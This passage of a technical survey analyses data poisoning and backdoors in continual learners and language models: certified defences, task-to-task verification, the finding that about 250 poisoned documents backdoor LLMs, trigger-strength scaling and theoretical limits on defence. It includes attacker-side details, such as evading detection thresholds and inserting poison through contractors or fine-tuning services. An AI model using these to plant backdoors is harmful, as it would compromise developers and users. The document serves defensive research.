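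The first two rows come from an impossibility theorem. It states that on some problems, no method that penalises weight change can guarantee convergence against these attacks, however it sets the penalty. The proof uses one weight with true value $w^*$. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of $w^*$, and the attacker adds $\Delta$ to all of them. If $c_t$ is the fraction of the old weight that the learner keeps, the expected error $m_t$ follows

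$$m_t-\Delta=c_t\,(m_{t-1}-\Delta).$$

If the product of all the $c_t$ goes to zero, the error converges to $\Delta$. If it doesn't, some of the initial error remains, even without an attack.

For non-shifted noise, the final weight is a weighted average of the measurements. Averaging $T$ measurements reduces the variance of independent noise by at most a factor of $T$. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to $T$, the error cannot vanish.

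In the shifted case, the argument applies to any learner. Measurements centred on $w^*+\Delta$ look like clean measurements of a different true value, so no method can tell them apart. However, the attacker in the proof poisons every task, while the theorem's definition of a frequent attack includes any fixed share of tasks. With a smaller share, the damage can be limited. Suppose an attacker shifts 10% of the measurements, the clean noise is normally distributed, and the learner stores every measurement and takes the median. After many tasks, its error is at most about 0.14 standard deviations, however large the shift. This learner doesn't fit Hu and Duan's framework, in which a learner keeps only the latest weights and a penalty, but it shows that failing to converge can mean a small, permanent error.

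This also explains why Bose and colleagues can certify attacks for which Hu and Duan prove that convergence is impossible. In the averaging example, 2% of samples at 10 pull the estimate about 0.2 away from the truth for as long as the attack lasts, but the error has a proven limit. The attacker in the running example poisons every week and has no reason to make the changes average out to zero, so Hu and Duan's theory doesn't guarantee convergence. A backdoor certificate doesn't require convergence, as long as the remaining error is too small to change a label.

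### Checking each task against the one before

If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. An obvious sign is an unusually large change in the weights. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting poisoned tasks from task vectors, the changes in weights from training on each task. It also shows that an attacker with no access to the model or to other tasks could reduce performance on both old and new tasks by poisoning a single task with standard image corruptions.

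Hu and Duan point out that a large change may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task correcting the effect of earlier poison. They resolve this ambiguity by combining the last two changes so that the weights before them cancel out.

The one-weight model shows how. Let $y_t$ be the best weight for task $t$ alone, and suppose each update keeps a fraction $r$ of the old weight, so that $w_t=r\,w_{t-1}+(1-r)\,y_t$. If $u_t=w_t-w_{t-1}$ is the latest change, Hu and Duan's score simplifies to

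$$d_t=\frac{|u_t-r\,u_{t-1}|}{1-r}=|y_t-y_{t-1}|.$$

The score is the distance between the two tasks' best weights, where a task's best weight is the one the learner would reach by training on that task alone. Suppose the true value is 0, earlier poison has left the weight at 5, and $r=0.9$. Two clean tasks then change the weight by −0.5 and −0.45, and the score is 0. If the second task is poisoned so that its best weight is 5, it changes the weight by only 0.05, but the score is 5.

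With many weights, the learner uses the curvature of the loss to remove the earlier weights in the same way, and compares only directions in which both tasks contain data. A score that is too high does not identify which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the learner discards both and restores the weights it had before either task.

Hu and Duan prove a guarantee for linear regression. They assume that all tasks share the same true weights $w^*$, that the attacker changes only labels, and that every direction of the data appears in a fixed share of the tasks. With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$ and a probability of at most $\delta$ of any false alarm, the expected squared distance between the final weights and $w^*$ is of order

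$$\frac{K^2}{\delta\,T}.$$

The penalty grows with the amount of data seen, so early and late samples affect the final weights equally. The poison's effect therefore never fades with time, though clean tasks dilute it. An attack that escapes detection can shift one task's best weights by order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$. $K$ such shifts, averaged over $T$ tasks, move the final weights by about $K\sqrt{T/\delta}/T$, and squaring this gives the rate.

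The threshold used in this proof is very loose. For $T=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 45 times the typical score of a clean pair. Hu and Duan also derive a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

The proof seems to have a gap when poisoned tasks are consecutive. Its bound on the size of an undetected shift uses the next task's score but doesn't account for poison in that task. In the one-weight model, an attacker could raise the shift by just under the threshold on each of several tasks, then lower it in the same way. Over ten tasks, the shifts could add up to about 30 thresholds instead of ten, making the squared error nine times as large. For a fixed $K$, the error still falls in proportion to $1/T$, but it grows faster with $K$ than the theorem states.

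The assumption that tasks share the same true weights is a bigger problem for a continual learner. A genuinely different task can score as high as an attack, and the learner would reject it. An attacker can also make poison conspicuous on purpose, because each alarm makes the learner lose two tasks, one of which may be clean. If those tasks contained the only examples of some class, the learner loses that class.

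### Noise in every task

When every task is poisoned, discarding suspicious tasks would leave nothing to learn from. For bounded, non-shifted attacks, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty on weight change. The attacker does the most damage by putting all the noise into the data direction to which the weights are most sensitive. The defence penalises change more heavily in the most vulnerable directions until the weights are equally sensitive to all of them, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

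The best penalty for linear regression has been derived for the case where the data of all tasks vary along the same set of directions. With this penalty, the squared weight error falls in proportion to $1/T$ in a special case where the set of vulnerable directions stays fixed. The bound for the standard penalty also falls in proportion to $1/T$, so the improvement is a constant factor. That factor can be large if the standard bound depends on a direction in which the data barely vary. In a simulation with eight weights and ten tasks, the new penalty reduced the error faster than the standard one.

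This defence relies on the attacker's changes averaging out to zero. An attacker planting a backdoor wants a consistent link between a trigger and a label, and creating that link shifts the average away from zero.

### Ten poisoned tasks out of a hundred

Hu and Duan split the training images of both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 into 100 tasks per dataset, with 500 images in each task. On CIFAR-100 they trained only a linear layer on 768 features from a fixed pretrained network, and on CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch. They poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks with shifted attacks. The learner flagged a pair of tasks when its score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the last five scores, a practical rule used instead of the theorem's threshold.

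The scores detected every poisoned task on both datasets. With verification, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to its level without an attack. Accuracy was a weak sign of poisoning, since it looked fairly stable even for the undefended learners, although they improved more slowly.

The attack on CIFAR-100 was very conspicuous because it added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task. It changed features rather than labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The test is useful evidence that the method can work outside its assumptions, but it is little guide to how the method would perform against an attacker who tries to stay below the threshold or changes two images out of 500.

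How well replay worked depended on the attack. With ten poisoned tasks, a replay learner did better than elastic weight consolidation, the standard penalty method. Hu and Duan explain that the stored clean images kept the model from drifting too far. When the attacker could poison every CIFAR-100 task with bounded noise, replay did much worse than the penalty methods, which they attribute to replay not penalizing weight changes.

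The two experiments differ in more than the number of poisoned tasks, so they don't show that frequency alone reversed the result. The rare attack was a crude shift with a total squared change of 38.4 million per task, while the frequent one was noise designed for the particular learner, with a limit of 2,000. Neither experiment included a trigger, and replay's advantage against rare attacks could disappear if some stored images contained triggers.

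### From low average loss to a limit on backdoors

A low average loss constrains a backdoor less when its trigger is rarer. If the error rate over all inputs is at most $e$ and a share $q$ of inputs contain the trigger, the error rate on triggered inputs could be as high as $e/q$. With an error rate of 1% and a trigger in one of every 10,000 inputs, this ratio is 100, which exceeds 1, so the backdoor could work every time.

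*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) explains when a model can be backdoored. It defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, how many irrelevant sets of inputs a model can memorise on top of a correct classifier. A backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for triggered inputs, but if it is zero, no attack can meet the paper's conditions for success.

Hu and Duan's theorem for linear regression bounds the error in the weights, which is much more informative than a bound on average loss. The following argument is not in their paper. For any input $x'$ of length at most $B$, with or without a trigger, the model's output differs from that of the true model by

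$$|w^\top x'-w^{*\top}x'|\;\le\;\lVert w-w^*\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\;\le\;B\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert.$$

If the expected squared weight error is at most $R$, the expected squared difference in output is at most $B^2R$. For $R=0.0001$ and $B=3$, the chance that the difference exceeds 0.5 is at most 0.36%. The bound covers all triggers at once, including one the attacker picks after seeing the weights. The true model's output could still change when the trigger is present.

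A bound on average loss would not give this result. Suppose a corner pixel is almost always black, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in clean images. If the weight on that pixel is wrong by 10, the average squared error rises by only 0.0001, but turning the pixel white changes the output by 10.

Suppose a pixel is always black in clean images, and the attacker inserts a few images in which it is white. The verification theorem doesn't cover this kind of backdoor, because it requires clean data in every direction and assumes the attacker cannot add white pixels. The inserted images are the only evidence about the pixel's weight, so later clean tasks cannot dilute their effect. With Hu and Duan's penalty and the noise level from their simulation, two such images move the weight about two thirds of the way to the attacker's goal, and ten move it 91% of the way, if the other weights have already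 settled.

Task-to-task verification would miss them too. Its score compares only what two consecutive tasks share, so it excludes the white pixel's direction if the pixel appears in only one of them. If the pixel appears in both with the same label, the tasks are consistent and the score stays low.

Bose and colleagues' image tests measured the attacker's success on clean data, so they don't cover backdoors either, but their theorem allows any loss. It can therefore be extended to triggers, though they do not do so. If a trigger changes the feature vector by at most $\rho$, it raises the hinge loss by at most $\rho\lVert w\rVert\le\rho/\sigma$. Let $C$ be the certificate for the loss on inputs outside the attacker's target class. Since every wrong label has a loss of at least 1,

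$$\text{long-run attack success rate}\;\le\;C+\frac{\rho}{\sigma}.$$

With the strongest regularisation tested, $\sigma=0.06$, a trigger of size 0.01 adds 0.17 to the bound. With the weakest, $\sigma=0.003$, it adds 3.3, making the bound useless. Trigger size is measured in the pretrained network's features, which a small patch on an image could change by much more than 0.01.

A guarantee for each input would be stronger than this average, but it is hard to compute exactly. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact robustness of a single prediction is NP-complete, even when the attacker can change only labels and uses no trigger.

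## How much poisoning a guarantee has to cover

A certificate protects a model only if the certificate's budget is at least as large as the attack. The votes described earlier covered a median of 448 inserted samples for handwritten digits, but only nine for small photographs. Whether these budgets are large enough depends on how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs and how many an attacker can get into the training data.

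### 250 documents

Researchers have often stated the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of a language model's training text, larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the required percentage stays fixed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

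The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest models had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds per combination, this made 72 models.

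The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Text was already visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size they tested, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model's data therefore had one poisoned document per billion tokens, and the backdoor still formed despite the clean text in between. These were single training runs on one kind of data, but they suggest that poison can build up in a continual learner even if it arrives rarely.

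Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. On the curve they fitted to these results, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. They warn that other curves would fit about as well.

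The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut it from 90 to 20. In another experiment, on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, an attacker who has to spread poisoned samples over many updates may need fewer of them.

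### Clean training after the poison

In the Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues also tested how well a backdoor survives further training on clean text. They trained the model until the trigger almost always made it switch from English to German, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, although all the backdoors had started out almost equally strong.

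Fine-tuning on clean data did more to weaken backdoors. When 100,000 clean examples followed the poison, the success rate of a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell to nearly zero. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour was faster still, but the developer has to know which behaviour to correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

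Earlier clean training can also make a model harder to poison. When all the poison came at the end of fine-tuning, 100 poisoned samples were enough but 20 were not, and the attacker needed more of them after 10,000 clean samples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full safety training that developers normally apply before release.

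### When the number changes

Several studies from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the numbers they find differ widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. They found that whether a backdoor formed depended on the number of poisoned examples, and none formed with fewer than 750. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights and at most 15 in one with 7 billion.

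| Training | Poisoned samples needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 600 million weights | at most 250 | 0.0035% |
| Pretraining, 13 billion weights | at most 250 | 0.00016% |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples | 50–90 | 5–9% |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100,000 examples | 50–90 | 0.05–0.09% |
| Adapter, 1.5 billion weights | 23 | 4.2% |

More complicated triggers need more poison. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With nine strings, some training runs did not learn the rule well enough from 10,000 samples, and with ten, most did not. A defender needed about as many labelled examples to learn the rule as the attacker needed to teach it. Defenders are therefore better off than with the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, which no efficient test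 can find. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so a developer has to plan for simple ones.

It is also unclear how far the 250-document result extends. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that gibberish is a simple target and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the success of fine-tuning attacks depended heavily on the model and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as the size of an attack that works, and developers shouldn't assume that smaller attacks will fail.

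### Less poison, stronger trigger

The required count also depends on how strong the trigger is. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a model small enough to solve exactly, a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic part. The clean data form two bell-shaped classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and changes the labels. To reach a fixed success rate, the attacker needs

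$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

The first rule holds for a purely linear model, and the second for a model that adapts its quadratic part to the trigger, as neural networks adapt their features to the data. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the adaptive one. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case. In experiments on three image datasets, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison share when the neural network learned its own features.

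Under the second rule, an attacker who doubles the trigger's strength needs only a sixteenth of the poison. The trigger limit is therefore very important in a certificate that limits both the poison and the trigger. A certificate that covers many poisoned samples but only faint triggers may not cover an attack with far fewer samples and a trigger slightly above the limit.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as consistent with the near-constant count, but the result doesn't fully explain that count. In their model, whether a fixed trigger works depends on the poisoned share of the data. If the clean data grew twentyfold and the number of poisoned samples stayed the same, the attacker would need a trigger about 2.1 times as strong. Souly and colleagues did not see the attack weaken in this way as the clean data grew.

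### What attackers can insert

The 13-billion-weight model's dataset was equivalent in size to 155 million documents of the poisoned documents' average length. A poisoning budget of 0.1% would allow 155,000 poisoned documents, more than 600 times as many as the attack used. Even a budget of 0.0002% would allow about 310, which is still more than the attack used. The percentage alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and a certificate should state the number of samples it covers.

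In a growing stream, the number of poisoned samples also rises even if their percentage stays constant. If 2,000 samples arrive each week in the running example and two of them are the attacker's, the poisoned share is always 0.1%, but the number of poisoned samples reaches 250 in week 125.

The best-known estimate for text from the web comes from Carlini and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues still relied on this estimate in 2025 and converted it to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. In a dataset as large as the one used to train the 13-billion-weight model, 0.27% would be about 418,000 poisoned documents, or 1,670 times the number that sufficed to backdoor that model. A share of 0.27% is also more than the roughly 0.1% that Wang and Feizi give as an example of what defences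 can tolerate.

There is less evidence about user feedback and commissioned data. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, but that the feasibility of this has been studied much less. Li, Liu and colleagues also consider attackers who don't need to infiltrate anything, because they upload their own data to a fine-tuning service, edit a model's weights directly or publish a poisoned adapter. Attackers who upload data may control the whole fine-tuning dataset, and a limit on poisoned samples doesn't apply to the other two kinds of attacker.

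### The most that any defence can tolerate

Ordinary training gains little protection from more clean data, but a defence can gain a lot. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a limit on this gain. Take one test input, and let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner can predict its label with a given reliability. If the developer has $N$ samples that may include poison, the conjecture states that every defence fails against some attack of expected size at most

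$$\text{a constant} \times \frac{N}{n}.$$

A learner fails here if it is right no more often than by guessing. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove samples. The conjecture covers only learners that get their answer from the data, since a learner that ignores the data and always outputs the correct label would be immune.

The reasoning is that a developer who needs $n$ samples to tell two possible worlds apart must be relying on evidence that appears in roughly one sample in $n$. An attacker who changes that fraction of the dataset can make one world look like the other. The paper proves the two halves of this argument for any pair of distributions, and the full conjecture for three kinds of task:

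- **Matching groups to labels.** The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into $k$ groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of $k$ samples, and poisoning on the order of $1/k$ of the data defeats it.
- **Memorising.** There are $m$ possible inputs with unrelated labels. The corresponding figures are $m$ and $1/m$.
- **Bell-shaped classes.** There are $k$ classes with equal spread. The figures are $k/\Delta$ and $\Delta/k$, where $\Delta$ is larger when the input is closer to its own class's centre than to the next.

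Suppose a memorising task has 500 possible inputs and ten labels, and the developer has 50,000 samples. Each input then appears about $50{,}000/500 = 100$ times. An attacker who removes all 100 copies of one input leaves the learner to guess its label. An attacker who can only insert samples can add 100 copies with one wrong label, so that the right and wrong labels appear equally often. Either way, no defence can tolerate more than about 100 changes.

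A vote comes fairly close to this limit. With 100 models that each train on 500 samples, about 63 have trained on the input and label it correctly. If the rest split their votes evenly over the ten labels, the correct label leads by about 63 votes and still wins if 31 models change their votes.

A better learner raises the limit by lowering $n$. With data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, the base models in a vote reached similar accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on traffic signs. The vote could then certify roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

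The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that this may overstate the threat to overall accuracy, because an attacker may need different poison for each input. This objection is weaker for backdoors, since one trigger can work on many inputs. The limit also applies to an attacker with a trigger, because the attacker can choose not to use it.

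By the voting formula, even a unanimous vote needs at least 500 models to tolerate the 250 documents inserted in the attack. If those models split the 13-billion-weight model's training data equally, each would get 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest model in the experiments. If every voter were instead as large as that smallest model, the data would be enough for 21 voters, which can tolerate at most ten poisoned documents.

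### A task that appears only once

A continual learner may collect millions of samples over the years, but this doesn't necessarily raise the limit for every task. The following argument is a deduction from the conjecture, not a published result, and assumes the unknown constant is 1.

Suppose 2,000 samples arrive each week, and any 500 of them are enough to learn to recognise an 8. If eights appear every week, a learner can tolerate about $104{,}000/500 = 208$ poisoned samples in a year's data. The attacker in the running example inserts 104, so a defence is possible in principle.

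Now suppose that eights appear only in week 3. That week's data tolerates about $2{,}000/500 = 4$ poisoned samples. Over $T$ weeks, the total number of samples grows to $2{,}000\,T$, but eights become rarer in the pooled data, so the number of samples needed to learn them grows to $500\,T$. The limit is

$$\frac{2{,}000\,T}{500\,T}=4,$$

however long the stream becomes.

The attacker's total keeps growing, because mislabelled eights can arrive in any week. At two samples a week, it passes four in week 3. A developer who knows that all genuine eights came in week 3 could ignore any that arrive later, but developers can rarely be sure of this with an open stream. If eights appear in a fraction $f$ of all weeks, the limit grows by $4f$ a week on average, so eights must appear in more than half of the weeks for the limit to grow faster than the attacker's total.

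Features from other tasks can reduce the number of samples needed. In the extreme case, a learner that already sorts digits perfectly into ten groups would need on the order of ten samples, and week 3 alone would tolerate on the order of 200 poisoned samples. But as with shared features in a vote, this is safe only if the features come from data that the attacker could not influence.

### Models with no room for a backdoor

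A developer could also try to choose a model that cannot learn a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, by Manoj and Blum, shows when this is possible for two-class tasks and a learner that fits its training data as well as it can. An attack requires memorisation capacity, which is the room to memorise labels for unusual inputs without changing any prediction on clean data.

Pixels that are always black in clean images, like the one in the previous section, leave room for backdoors. If a linear classifier uses 784 pixels and 100 of them are always black, the capacity is at least 100, and an attacker could plant 100 different backdoors at once. If the classifier has many more weights than the clean data needs, even a random pattern is likely to work as a trigger.

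Manoj and Blum also proved, four years before the 250-document experiments, that the amount of clean data need not matter. If the capacity is above zero, the number of poisoned samples that suffices is of order

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the model is, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear. But $V$ generally grows with the number of weights, so the formula doesn't explain why the same 250 documents worked on models of such different sizes.

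The capacity is zero for linear classifiers if clean samples can fall anywhere in a convex region that contains all possible inputs. Any change to the classifier then changes some clean predictions. The theorem rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, but not one that lowers it slightly, and a developer might overlook such a small drop.

Wide coverage is not enough for more flexible models. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the correct label switches twice over this range. A model that can switch 12 times has a capacity of at least five, because it can use its ten spare switches to give wrong labels at five isolated points, which clean samples almost never hit. A continual learner needs spare flexibility for tasks that haven't arrived yet, so its developer can hardly remove all the flexibility that a backdoor could use.

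Restricting the learner may at least make poisoning detectable. Manoj and Blum show that if triggers are smaller than the gap between the two classes, a linear classifier with a suitable limit on its weights cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned samples perfectly. The remaining error shows that something is wrong. But the proof needs many poisoned samples, on the order of 10,000 if the longest input is ten times the gap and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

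### Assumptions a defender would have to check

A budget is an assumption that a developer can sometimes enforce. For example, Wang and Feizi suggest that a developer who collects data continuously can date each sample by when it first arrived, so an attacker cannot backdate it. Other limits depend on facts the developer may never learn, such as how many accounts belong to one person. Even a correct assumption may not be enough when a fixed share of updates is poisoned, because Hu and Duan proved that penalty methods cannot guarantee convergence in some of these cases.

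| Budget | What the defender would have to verify | What would break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | The attacker's samples stay below the limit over the whole history, including the data behind any pretrained starting model | The attacker keeps contributing, or opens new accounts after reaching a cap |
| Fixed number per update | Each contributor can add only a few samples per update, and the defender knows how many contributors may work together | One person controls many accounts, or a single intrusion alters a whole week's data |
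| Fixed share of updates | The remaining updates contain no poison at all, for example because all their data comes from a trusted source | One poisoned sample a week makes every update a poisoned one |
| Fixed time span | Timestamps are honest, nobody can alter stored data later, and the defender knows the earliest possible start of the attack or its longest possible duration | The attack began before anyone was looking, or continues at a low rate for years |
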